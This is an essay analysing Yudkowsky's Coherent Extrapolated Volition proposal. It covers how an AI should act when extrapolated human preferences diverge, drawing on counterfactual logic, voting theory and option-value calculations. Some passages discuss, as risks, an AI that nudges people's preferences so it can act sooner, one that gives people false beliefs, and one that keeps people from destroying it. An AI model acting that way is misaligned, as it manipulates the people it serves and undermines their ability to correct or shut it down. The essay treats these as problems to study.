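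David Lewis's *Philosophical Papers Volume II* explains *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if things were different, by the similarity of possible worlds. Roughly, "if you struck this match, it would light" is true if the match lights in all the worlds most like ours in which you strike it. When nothing singles out one run of the extrapolation, the runs resemble worlds equally similar to ours. If humanity wants to keep private property in some runs and abolish it in others, it is false that humanity would want to keep it and also false that humanity would want to abolish it.

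Other questions about what would have happened also lack a single answer. The composer Bizet was French, and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Lewis accepted neither answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains, because they might both have been Italian or both have been French.

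On Lewis's reading, it is a fact that both statements about property are false, so the reading doesn't strictly imply that there is no fact. A machine shouldn't infer from this that humanity is indifferent, because everybody has a firm opinion in every run.

On Lewis's reading, even a 99.9999 percent chance also isn't enough. If you jumped, there is a minute chance that quantum effects would carry all your particles to the moon, so it isn't true that you would come down. Hájek accepts this result in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. By the same standard, if people welcomed becoming paperclips in one run out of a trillion, it would be false that humanity would want not to become paperclips. But as Kocurek explains, Hájek thinks counterfactuals are still useful because related statements about chances are true. You would very probably come down, and humanity would very probably object to becoming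 paperclips. A machine could act on those statements.

Robert Stalnaker disagreed with Lewis and held that there is always exactly one closest world, so humanity would want either to keep private property or to abolish it. For Bizet and Verdi, he argued that our idea of similarity is vague, and that some ways of making it precise would make Bizet Italian while others would make Verdi French. Logicians handle such cases with a method called *supervaluation*, in which a statement is true only if it is true on every way of making the vague idea precise. "Humanity would want to keep private property" is then neither true nor false, but it is true that humanity would want either to keep it or to abolish it. This fits better than Lewis's reading with the claim that there is no fact about what humanity wants, although the only missing fact is which of the two it would want. If people want something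 in every run, such as that nobody should starve, it is still true that humanity would want it.

Ordinary speech provides an argument for Stalnaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people think there is a 50 percent chance that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped. On Lewis's reading, "it would have landed heads" is definitely false, so they should put the chance at zero. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, uses such judgments to defend Stalnaker's principle that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" must be true.

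However, *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle implies that physicalism, the view that everything depends on physical facts, is false. The paper accepts both the principle and this consequence, but a reader who is more confident of physicalism could reject both. In *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, Williamson (1988) sides with Lewis and distinguishes denying that something would happen from asserting that it would not.

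Kocurek defends a view on which a counterfactual can be unsettled without being false. He compares such a counterfactual to a claim about the future. Nothing may yet settle whether it will rain next month, but that doesn't make "it will rain" false, and we can still consider it likely. Similarly, we could be 70 percent confident that humanity would want to keep private property while admitting that nothing settles whether it would.

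A different approach is to say that the statement is true to degree 0.7, which is different from being 70 percent likely to be true. If a glass is 70 percent full, "the glass is full" might be true to degree 0.7, even though there is nothing more to learn about the water. On this reading, there is a fact about what humanity would want, but it is a matter of degree. A machine could wrongly take the number as an instruction to keep 70 percent of property private and abolish the rest, which nobody wants in any run.

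We could also treat "humanity wants to keep private property" as incomplete, like "it is raining" when nobody has said where. Humanity wants to keep private property relative to some runs of the extrapolation and to abolish it relative to others, and there is no further fact about what it wants overall. This reading supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it also creates a temptation to let a machine pick any run, make it come true and raise people to approve of the result.

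Finally, the statement might be true if it is probable enough. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb, 2012) allows a counterfactual to be true despite exceptions, as long as they are not too widespread. The simplest version sets a probability threshold. At 60 percent, "humanity would want to keep private property" counts as true, but at 95 percent, neither that statement nor "humanity would want to abolish private property" does.

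Setting a probability threshold for truth causes trouble when we combine statements. Kocurek gives Hájek's objection, which uses a coin that lands heads 99.99 percent of the time. If a probability of 99.9 percent is enough to make a statement true, then for each of a billion tosses it is true that the coin would land heads. It seems to follow that the coin would land heads a billion times in a row, which is practically impossible.

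A machine could make the same mistake when writing a constitution. Suppose the constitution has 100 clauses, and people would want each one in 96 percent of runs, independently of the others. With a threshold of 95 percent, humanity would want each clause. But people would want the whole constitution in only 1.7 percent of runs. In the other 98.3 percent they would reject at least one clause, so by the same threshold humanity would also reject at least one clause. The machine therefore has to test the whole constitution as well as each clause.

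| What makes "humanity would want X" true | X in 70 percent of runs | X in 99.9 percent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run yields X | False | False |
| X is true on every way of settling which run counts | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Truth comes in degrees | True to degree 0.7 | True to degree 0.999 |
| Truth is relative to a run | True in some runs, false in others | True in some runs, false in others |
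| At least 95 percent of runs yield X | False | True |

Lewis's reading, supervaluation and truth relative to a run all support Yudkowsky's conclusion, at least in the sense that we cannot truly say that humanity wants X or that it wants not-X. But the result is too strong, because on these readings the slightest spread is enough and the difference between 70 and 99.9 percent is irrelevant. Yudkowsky required *sufficient* spread, and he was satisfied with a prediction that was 99 percent certain.

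The amount of spread matters only on the other two readings. On the degree reading, there is always some fact about what humanity would want, though a degree of 0.5 favors neither side. On the threshold reading, humanity would want neither answer if neither is probable enough. The most defensible version of the claim therefore separates truth from action. Whenever runs differ at all, there may be no settled fact about what humanity would want, but a machine can still act if one answer is likely enough for what is at stake.

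### Failure on one question and on every question

The argument applies to each question separately. If runs differ about pizza toppings, there may be no fact about which ones humanity would want. But if every run agrees that nobody should be killed, humanity would want that on all five readings.

We could conclude that humanity wants nothing only if the runs disagreed on every important question. How likely this is depends on the number of attractors. Suppose there are three, each with random answers to ten yes-or-no questions. All three agree on a given question with probability 1/4, so the chance that they agree on none of the ten is only 6 percent. With 20 attractors, the chance that all of them agree on a given question is about one in 500,000, so they almost certainly agree on none of the ten.

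Real attractors would not have random answers, because every extrapolation starts from people who eat, sleep and fear death. Total failure would probably require many attractors, including some that have lost nearly all connection with what people care about now. But one bizarre attractor can break unanimity on a question, so a machine that requires unanimity may find total failure where one that allows rare exceptions would find a lot of agreement.

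The wording of a question also affects how much the runs agree. People in different runs may disagree about private property but agree that nobody should go hungry, and presumably they all want things to go well. That last agreement is useless because it doesn't rule out anything a machine might do, whereas agreement that nobody should be killed rules out a great deal.

### Blaming the procedure

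Yudkowsky blames the procedure if extrapolated volitions give incoherent answers on every question, as he does in the paperclip case. He writes on Arbital that if only some questions get incoherent answers, a Friendly AI should leave those questions alone.

Yudkowsky argues from what it means to help. Suppose two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You look for one that both would like and that isn't poisonous. If there is none, you might flip a coin to decide whose taste to follow. You could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like now. Yudkowsky concludes that a theory is wrong about what helping means if it implies that even this doesn't help them.

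This reply might seem to make the convergence hypothesis untestable, because someone could count any agreement as confirmation and dismiss any procedure that doesn't find agreement as silly.

Sometimes the instrument is faulty. If a thermometer in boiling water shows 20 degrees, we can justify replacing it because we have other evidence that the water is hot. An invented example shows how much depends on such evidence. Suppose half of all plausible procedures are sound, and a sound procedure indicates agreement exactly when people would converge, while an unsound one indicates agreement half the time, whether or not they would.

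We start out 99 percent sure that people would converge on not wanting to be killed. If a procedure that we are 50 percent sure is sound finds no agreement even on this, our confidence in convergence should fall only to 97 percent, while our confidence in the procedure should fall to 2 percent. But suppose the question is what to do with distant galaxies, and we start out only 50 percent sure that people would converge. The same finding should then lower our confidence in convergence to 25 percent and leave our confidence in the procedure at 50 percent.

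Yudkowsky's reply is therefore reasonable where we have strong independent evidence of what people want, such as the effort they put into staying alive. It would be a poor defense of a procedure that found no agreement about what to do with galaxies, because we have no such evidence there.

Programmers can test even the belief that people would converge on not being killed by counting how many extrapolation procedures fail to find that agreement. If five independently designed procedures all failed to find it, our confidence should fall from 99 percent to 29 percent. Failures from five variants of one design would be much weaker evidence, because the variants could all share the same flaw.

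Yudkowsky also warns that no project should take a dozen tries at defining CEV. He thinks the first attempt to pass would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden. The same invented numbers support his warning. If people would not in fact converge, half of the procedures are unsound and half of those wrongly report agreement, so each procedure has a one in four chance of reporting it. In twelve tries, the chance of at least one false success is 97 percent.

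He also concedes that if every reasonable construal of extrapolated volition failed, we might need an entirely different notion of helping, though he insists that it still shouldn't involve bringing people juice they don't know is poisoned. So evidence could count against convergence, at least in principle. But he doesn't say how many failures it would take, or what makes a construal reasonable. Programmers would have to write down both before seeing any results. Otherwise they could gradually come to call a procedure reasonable only if it produced agreement.

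### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

Political scientists have had a similar argument about voting. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker claimed that there is no identifiable will of the people for elections to reveal. Gerry Mackie, Riker's best-known critic, writes that this view of democratic voting as arbitrary and meaningless was close to orthodoxy in American political science.

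Riker relied partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) says Riker argued that the theorem shows there is no general will.

Before the three neighbors discussed the empty plot, majorities of them preferred the park to housing, housing to the school, and the school to the park. Suppose they vote on two options first and then match the winner against the third. The school wins if they start with the park against housing, the park wins if they start with housing against the school, and housing wins if they start with the school against the park. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the result, although nobody changes their mind.

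Riker concluded that democracy needs a more modest justification, which is that citizens can vote out officials they disapprove of. In the chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, Mackie argues that this justification fails too. An obvious difficulty is that removing an official also takes a vote, and if the results of votes are meaningless, it's hard to see why this one should be an exception.

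Mackie's main reply, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), is that Riker's factual premise is wrong. Ingham (2013) credits him with the most detailed version of this argument. The book re-examines the historical cases in which Riker thought he had found majority cycles, including the election of Abraham Lincoln. According to the legal scholar Don Herzog's review, Mackie demolishes every one.

A simple calculation also suggests that cycles need not be common. If a large electorate ranked options at random, a majority cycle would occur about 9 percent of the time with three options and about 25 percent with five. Real voters don't rank options at random, and List and colleagues found that discussion can make their preferences more orderly. A post on Econlib criticizes Riker for showing almost no interest in research on public opinion. It also questions which major issues his argument applies to,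 citing the popularity of the minimum wage as an apparent counterexample.

Even when a group's preferences form a cycle, there can be a fact about what it doesn't want. Suppose somebody proposes a toxic waste dump for the empty plot, and all three neighbors rank it last. The dump loses to every other option, so no order of votes can select it. There may be no fact about which of the other three options the group wants, but there is a fact that it doesn't want the dump. Similarly, if extrapolation runs agree only in rejecting a world turned into paperclips, there is still a fact that humanity doesn't want that world.

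The comparison also fails in a more important way. A voting cycle arises because people disagree and their preferences are hard to combine. In the private property example, everyone in a run agrees, so there are no conflicting preferences to combine. The neighbors, however, might end up with the same cycle in every run, so a machine could predict perfectly that they would never have a stable majority.

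Even if Mackie is right that cycles are rare, runs of an extrapolation might not converge. His kind of evidence can't settle that question, because the votes cast in Lincoln's day don't show what the same voters would have come to want if they had heard the arguments in a different order.

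## Leaving options open

Suppose humanity keeps private property in some runs of an extrapolation and abolishes it in others, and no run is the right one. The machine then has no answer to carry out, but it still has to do something about property, even if it only leaves present arrangements alone. Yudkowsky says it should leave options open.

### The rule and where it comes from

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky writes that where humanity's course shows significant spread, the machine should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people mature and make more decisions. The machine would therefore extrapolate, wait while people decide something, and extrapolate again from the people they have become.

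He restated the rule in an August 2008 forum comment, which LessWrong quotes without a date on its CEV page. He denied ever saying that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He explained that "coherent" refers to the parts of a volition that the machine may act on. Where there are several attractors, the machine "should hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". *Satisficing* means choosing something good enough by a stated standard, instead of the best.

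The 2004 sentence is about humankind, while the comment describes a machine run on one "extrapolated human". The comment's requirement is also weaker. Nobody can keep every option open, since even planting a tree rules out some uses of the ground, but a machine might be able to keep a good enough path open to each attractor.

Together, the two texts tell the machine to act where runs agree and, where they don't, to keep acceptable paths open and let people choose among them. In the property example, it would feed the hungry, because people want that in every run. It would leave the land registers intact but avoid building ownership so deeply into the economy that nobody could abolish it later.

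### Forbidding and steering

The essay also makes it easier for extrapolated volitions to stop something than to start it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

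He explains this by comparing how much of the future each instruction closes off. Suppose ten yes-or-no decisions determine the future, giving 1,024 possible futures. If the machine wrongly forbids one of them, people still have 1,023, but if it wrongly steers them into one, they lose all the others.

But a prohibition can close off as many options as a command. "Never let anyone live without cheesecake" requires everyone to have cheesecake. Small prohibitions also add up. If 20 attractors each rule out 50 futures, with no overlap, only 24 of the 1,024 remain. Making vetoes easy therefore keeps options open only if the vetoes are few and narrow.

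Arbital applies a similar idea to disagreement between people. Most of humanity probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so even a small group that strongly opposed this should be able to prevent it.

Yudkowsky demoted these rules to optional extras in the essay itself. He argues for leaving such extras out of the starting procedure because they are complicated, they are guesses, and they are often harder to remove than to add. In his example, if the starting rules require people to compromise on every change, people who want to drop that requirement have to compromise on how to drop it.

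So he demoted the easier veto partly to keep options open. He used the same argument against a machine that gives each person their own wish. People could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but once everyone had a private wish, nobody's volition could change the rules for how the wishes interact.

He was more relaxed about the choice of starting procedure. Several procedures might revise themselves into different endpoints, each good enough and each the best by its own criterion. His response to that was "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He wrote that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", because somebody has to pick a starting procedure before the machine can consult anyone's extrapolated volition.

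### How sure to be before committing

The rule doesn't specify how much agreement is enough to act on. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on.

A machine could build a dam that would flood a valley. If people would choose the dam, building it now is worth 10. If they wouldn't, building it is worth −30, because nobody can restore the valley. Waiting for people to decide is worth 8 whatever they choose, because they get what they want, but later.

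If p is the probability that people would choose the dam, building now is worth 10p − 30(1 − p). This exceeds the value of waiting, which is 8, only if p is above 0.95. If a longer delay reduces the value of waiting to 4, the threshold falls to 0.85. If waiting is still worth 8 but a mistake is worth −3,000, the threshold rises to about 0.9993.

The machine could also rule out the dam forever. Suppose this is worth 10 if people would reject the dam and 0 if they would want it, since they would only have to do without. Ruling it out is better than waiting if p is below 0.2. With these numbers, the machine has to be 95 percent sure that people would want the dam before building it, but only 80 percent sure that they would reject it before ruling it out. A veto is easier here because of the harm an irreversible mistake would do, and it needs no special rule in its favor.

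Someone who overlooks the option to wait will act too soon. If the only choices are to build the dam now or rule it out forever, building is better whenever p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, building now is worth 6 and ruling it out is worth 1, but waiting is worth 8. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice available *option value*. Here it is 2 points, the difference between waiting and building now.

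The threshold falls sharply if the machine can undo its action. Suppose it could build a temporary dam and remove it if people objected, leaving them with an outcome worth 6. Building would then be worth 10p + 6(1 − p), which is better than waiting whenever p is above 0.5. So the machine can leave options open and still do a good deal, provided people can reverse what it does.

Options can be valuable even if you expect to learn nothing about them. Suppose you are booking a table for next month, and there is a 60 percent chance that you will want fish and a 40 percent chance that you will want steak. Getting the dish you want is worth 10, and the other is worth 4. A table at a fish restaurant is worth 7.6 on average, while a table at a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. You already know what both dishes taste like, so the extra 2.4 comes from being able to choose once you know which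 one you want.

### Waiting for information and waiting for a choice

The dam calculation uses only the overall probability, so it doesn't distinguish between cases where people's choice is already settled but unknown to the machine and cases where it is still open. The machine should treat these cases differently.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people are certain to choose the dam, and a 20 percent chance that their choice is still open, with even odds that they choose it. The probability that they would choose it is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A study can show which situation they are in, but the extra delay subtracts 1 point.

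If the study finds that people are certain to choose the dam, the machine builds it, and the result is worth 9. If it finds that their choice is open, no further study can help, so the machine waits for them to decide, and the result is worth 7. On average, this plan is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, compared with 8 for waiting without a study and 6 for building at once.

A machine that lacks information can shorten the wait by investigating harder, but when the choice is open, more computing power only gives a more precise estimate of the odds. The machine could press people for an answer, but that might change what they choose. If they never decide, the machine has to either keep the valley dry indefinitely or press them by setting a deadline.

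### Good enough in every run

Sometimes the machine has to act before people have decided. The woman from the earlier example becomes a pacifist in 50 percent of runs, a soldier in 30 percent and a hermit in 20 percent. Suppose she needs somewhere to live now. The machine could put her in a pacifist commune (Plan X), give her a small house between a town, a barracks and a forest (Plan Y), or leave her where she is.

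| | If she becomes a pacifist | If she becomes a soldier | If she becomes a hermit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan X** | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| **Plan Y** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| **Do nothing** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

A machine that maximizes expected value picks the commune. A machine that requires at least 4 in every run picks the house.

In an expected-value calculation, the pacifist's large gain offsets the hermit's loss, but if the woman becomes a hermit, she gets none of that gain. A defender of expected value can reply that she might accept the gamble today, before she knows who she will become. Some people would accept it, and the machine could ask her whether she does.

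Satisficing also requires fewer comparisons between her possible selves. Suppose the hermit rates everything on a scale 100 times as large, so that the house is worth 500 to her. The expected value of Plan Y rises to 104, and the machine now chooses the house only because the units changed. A satisficing machine would check whether the house is good enough by the hermit's own standard, which becomes 400 on her new scale, and would get the same answer as before.

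The standard is hard to choose. If it is set at 4, only the house passes, and if it is set at 6, nothing does. If each possible self sets her own standard, a fanatical one can reject every plan by accepting nothing less than converting the whole planet. The machine could ignore sufficiently rare runs, but it would then need a cutoff for rarity, and the woman might turn out to be in one of the ignored runs.

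So far, satisficing has meant finding one plan that is acceptable in every run. The phrase "satisficing avenues" suggests a weaker requirement, that each possible self have a way to reach an acceptable life later. Suppose the commune lets people leave at any time, and a woman who became a soldier or a hermit could move on to a life worth 9. Plan X would then be worth 10, 9 and 9, which is better than the house in every run. If the commune doesn't let people leave, Plan X fails again. So for a machine that keeps avenues open, the right to leave can matter more than the choice of place.

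### Options that exclude each other

Some options can't stay open together. In the earlier example of the three neighbors, somebody has to do something with the empty plot while they argue. Turning a park into housing later is easier than turning housing back into a park, so a machine that leaves options open will make the plot a park for now. The rule therefore favors whoever wants the most reversible outcome, in this case Cleo, who gets the park she wanted for as long as the argument lasts.

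The machine could reduce this bias by compensating the others for the wait, or by setting a date when the park closes unless people renew it. It can't remove the bias, because the plot has to be in some state in the meantime. Private property has the same problem, since every interim rule about who may use what is closer to one side's proposal than the other's.

Keeping an important choice open sometimes means removing a smaller one. Yudkowsky suggests that a future humanity might define a range of good-enough starting points for a mind, and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. This overrides what the child wants today so that the adult they become can choose later.

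People alive now are also poor judges of which options later people should have. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He writes that most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have asked whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects some of our own future to horrify us however well things go. A machine built in 1800 that kept open only the futures people found acceptable then would have ruled out our present.

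### Delay and inaction

Waiting can lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so some three billion would die during a fifty-year debate about whether to end aging. Yudkowsky treats aging and death as a background rule of the present world, and writes that he would prefer the opposite.

In this case, acting may leave more options open than waiting. If a machine offers an optional treatment for aging, people who take it can still decide later how long to live, but people who die waiting for it can't. A society whose members don't age might lose something valuable that comes from generations replacing each other, but it could debate that loss and perhaps reverse it.

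Where no such option exists, the harm from delay should lower the standard of certainty. Suppose an immediate decision about the dam would be worth 10 points, and each year of waiting for it subtracts half a point. If people need four years to decide, waiting is worth 8 and the threshold for building is 0.95, as before. If they need 12 years, the threshold is 0.85, and if they need 24, it is 0.70. Only the remaining wait matters, so a machine that has already waited 12 years and expects an answer next year should be almost 99 percent sure before it builds without one.

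The machine can't escape responsibility by doing nothing, because inaction also has effects. *Constructive Alignment* argues that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, since every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and this changes what people come to want. In an extreme example from Arbital, the machine stays out of the way for a thousand years, and by then everyone might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. The spread would then end without people having decided anything.

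A cautious designer might let the machine act only if the result would be no worse than inaction under every possible set of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* describes a test of this kind that Carroll and colleagues proposed, and warns that it would often lead the machine to do nothing, since inaction always passes.

This test can go wrong, as it does with the woman's housing. Plan Y fails it because, as a pacifist, she would be slightly better off staying where she is (6 instead of 5). The machine therefore leaves her there, although in half of the runs this gives her a life worth only 1. A satisficing machine treats inaction as another plan and rejects it because 1 is below the threshold of 4.

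### A machine that influences the choice it waits for

A superintelligence that waits for people to decide will probably also be their doctor, librarian and adviser, so by the time they choose, it will have influenced them in many ways. Yudkowsky noticed part of this problem. The machine predicts what people will value, but its own output is one of the main influences on those values, so the calculation depends on its own result. In 2004 he was still working out how to avoid an infinite recursion.

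Technology already has effects of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, without any direct persuasion. It also cites research showing that generative AI tools improved individual performance in creative work but made people's work less diverse. By analogy, a helpful machine could unintentionally reduce the spread in what people want, without anyone noticing.

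A machine that maximized these payoffs could have a reason to do this deliberately. At p = 0.9, waiting for the decision about the dam is worth 8. But if the machine could nudge people until p reached 0.96, building at once would be worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 8.4, so it would gain by making people more predictable and then building without waiting for their decision.

One remedy is to ignore any agreement that the machine has produced. This requires estimating what people would have wanted without its influence, and Arbital's example of accidental bliss suggests that a world without the machine may also be a poor standard.

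*Constructive Alignment* suggests a more modest approach. It separates the AI's actions from how the system presents information and frames choices, and says designers and institutions should govern the presentation. It also proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences or beliefs, even when a larger shift would score better.

Suppose people choose the dam 70 percent of the time after one accurate presentation and 40 percent of the time after another. Neither presentation is neutral, but the machine could show people both and tell them how each tends to affect the result. Someone other than the machine could also write the presentations. Every available method influences the choice to some extent, but people can at least keep the machine from picking a presentation for the result it tends to produce.

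### Why an actual decision counts for more than simulated ones

Suppose 70 percent of the simulations keep private property, but real humanity then abolishes it. The simulated people knew more and had thought longer, so it isn't obvious why the machine should follow real humanity's decision.

When well-informed runs differ only because of chance or the order of arguments, the minority hasn't made an error. Real people who abolish property are doing what 30 percent of their well-informed counterparts did. If the runs had disagreed because some contained mistakes, it would be better to correct the mistakes than to follow whatever people happened to decide.

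The simulated people had no better way to settle the question either. Yudkowsky points out that people can't get an answer from their volitions if consulting them is their only method, because the wiser versions of themselves would do the same and nobody would ever think about the question itself. At some point a person has to decide, and where nothing else settles the matter, a simulated person has no special authority to decide for a real one.

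Real people also have to live with the result. Imagine a man who could have been equally happy marrying either of two women. He marries one, and after ten years his promises, children and shared history with her give him strong reasons to stay. A simulation in which he married the other woman gives him no reason to leave. Similarly, a society that decides to keep private property will make contracts and plan lives around it, which gives the society reasons to keep it that no simulated society could provide.

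An actual decision also changes later extrapolations. Suppose the woman joins the pacifists, and the machine's new runs end in pacifism 90 percent of the time, soldiering 6 percent and a hermitage 4 percent. Her decision has lowered the chance that two runs disagree from 0.62 to 0.18, which further computing could not have done.

However, people can become attached to a choice for bad reasons. According to *Constructive Alignment*, psychologists have found that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain. Preferences are likely to be weak or uncertain on many of the questions where runs diverge. People also persist in failing projects because of what they have already invested. So people's happiness with a decision ten years later is weak evidence that they chose well, or even freely. Checking at the time whether they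 understood the choice and could have refused is more informative.

A person's actual decision does not always override their extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky thinks a genie wouldn't help Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway because he insisted. If the extrapolation runs agree that Fred would be horrified by the result, a machine following CEV can overrule him. An actual decision has special authority only where the runs disagree and every path is acceptable.

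Yudkowsky expected the area left to people's own decisions to grow. He thought direct voting was a bad idea because people's decisions don't match their volitions. As people become wiser, the two should come closer together, until their votes could determine their volition directly. He also thought that at least some key decisions belong to people alive now, though "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". That qualification is a reason to keep even a popular decision reversible where possible. If one generation could permanently fix the answer for everyone after it, waiting for people to decide would only delay the loss of options.

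### AI designed to preserve human power

Some recent research tries to make preserving options part of an AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a machine that increases people's ability to reach many different goals without guessing which goals they have. CEV leaves options open where it fails to work out what people would want, but this machine would do so from the start, so it would not need to know whether anybody's volition converges.

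For each possible goal, the machine estimates the probability that a person could achieve it. It squares these probabilities, adds them up, and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably choose either of two outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, can achieve each outcome with probability 1/2 at best, and so has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Squaring therefore makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones.

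The researchers tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and part of the map. The robot was not given the person's destination. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a machine can help a person without being given their goal. But there was only one person, and opening the door took nothing from anybody, so the test did not cover conflicts between options or changes in what the person wanted.

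*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the theory further from a list of axioms, without new experiments. It shows that the machine wouldn't offer as many options as possible, because people make mistakes. Suppose a woman is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. By the paper's formula, the best menu for her has 19 options, which gives her 2.4 bits of power. Five options give her 1.8 bits, and 100 give her only 1.5, because she usually picks the wrong one.

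The machine would also check before doing something irreversible. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once and then obey. By the example's formula, this raises her chance of getting what she wants, minus a small deduction for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower the figure slightly, because she might fail to confirm an order that she meant.

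People can use their options better if they know how the machine will respond. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect it to keep people's options open by making binding commitments that limit its own behavior.

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer, so the measure gives extra weight to people who have few. In the 2025 version, no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice between two options. But the combined gains of two such people can, for example if each goes from two options to eight. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham give a formula for how much extra weight protects that last choice against the combined gains of a given number of people. For eight billion people, the parameter that controls the weight has to be about 33, instead of the 1 they chose in 2025.

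The most serious objection is that counting options ignores what they are worth. The neutrality axiom in the 2026 paper requires the measure to depend only on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Suppose a prisoner can choose whether to see her daughter again, which gives her 1 bit. If the prison replaced this choice with a choice among eight wallpapers, she would have 3 bits. She would be far worse off, but her score would rise unless seeing her daughter opened up other choices later.

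Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the machine gradually learns people's goals and weights the options accordingly. The weights could also come from runs of an extrapolation. If the prisoner cared deeply about her daughter in nearly every run and hardly ever about wallpaper, the machine would protect the visits. But a mistake in the extrapolation could then deprive people of options they would have wanted, a risk that an unweighted measure avoids.

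They also acknowledge the worrying possibility that the machine would give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate and achieve more of their goals. They propose a penalty for such deception but haven't tested it.

The machine would also usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because it predicts that they would be less powerful without its help. Yudkowsky instead wanted the machine to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions were against having such a machine. A machine that only counts options might deny people the option of getting rid of it in order to preserve all their other options.

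## Other ways to settle questions on which volitions diverge

Leaving options open doesn't help when an option is about to disappear. Suppose a large comet will pass through the inner solar system once, and anyone who wants to use it has to start within months. Some people want to steer it into Mars, where its ice would become a sea. Others want to hollow it out and send it to another star with ten thousand people inside. Half the ice would be too little for either project, and waiting would rule out both.

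In every run of a machine's extrapolation, 60 percent of people would want the sea and 40 percent the ship. Each group values its own project at 10, and values both the other project and an unused comet at 0. Neither group has made a mistake that better information could correct, and there is no time to wait.

### Trying another procedure

The programmers might suspect that their extrapolation procedure is at fault and try a different one. Yudkowsky allows this, but not a procedure that forces people's volitions to agree, since it would no longer be asking what humanity wants. He thinks a machine may search for a procedure that finds agreement if the search meets five conditions:

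- It looks only for coherence and ignores everything else about the results.
- It covers only a small number of procedures.
- It stops at a procedure that is good enough, instead of looking for the one that produces the most agreement.
- No procedure in it creates agreement where none exists.
- A person he calls the Last Judge looks at the actual answer and checks that it makes sense.

In his example, the machine varies how far it extrapolates people and tries only two of the possible orders of evaluation. If neither order works, it stops and reports that humankind doesn't seem to want anything.

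The first condition stops anyone from choosing a procedure because it favors the sea. The third matters because the procedures that produce the most agreement may also change people the most. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, agents with different starting points agreed more often when they cared less about their initial views.

Even if the second order of evaluation leads everyone in the extrapolation to agree on the sea, running the same procedure again with a different random seed might lead everyone to agree on the ship. The search would then have removed the disagreement between people, but its result would vary from run to run. The machine would detect this only if it ran each procedure several times.

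If the whole extrapolation fails, the programmers can also start again with a different design. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating a single idealized human, the same human with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He allows about three tries, or 1.6 bits of influence. He calls it gerrymandering to search through satisfactory designs for one that suits the programmer especially well.

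But a choice between two projects takes only 1 bit. Suppose the programmers secretly want the sea, and each design has an even chance of favoring it. With three designs to choose from, the chance that at least one favors the sea is 7/8. The cap keeps them from shaping the future in detail, but it hardly limits their power over the comet. Three tries also make an error more likely. If each procedure has a one in four chance of wrongly reporting agreement, as in the earlier example, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the three does so.

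The process would be safer if the programmers couldn't see which project a design favors. The Last Judge could help by answering only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else. Even then, a judge who wanted the sea could reject every design that favored the ship, and each new attempt would give the next judge another chance to do the same.

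### Accepting whatever the seed selects

Yudkowsky would accept any of several good-enough endpoints. But he suggested that the machine could first survey the possible starting procedures and endpoints, and estimate what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one was clearly best.

He joked that he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the program's random seeds, then auction them on eBay as the dice that determined the fate of the human species. Thirteen dice can land in about 13 billion ways, and thirteen is the fewest that can cover the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed, the length of his two example seeds. The roll would settle 32 bits of choice, far more than the 4 bits programmers would take by flipping through sixteen designs, which he warned them against. But the dice don't give anyone influence, because nobody can tell which seeds lead to the sea. If the programmers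 could roll the dice, simulate the result and roll again, they would have as much influence as by choosing between designs.

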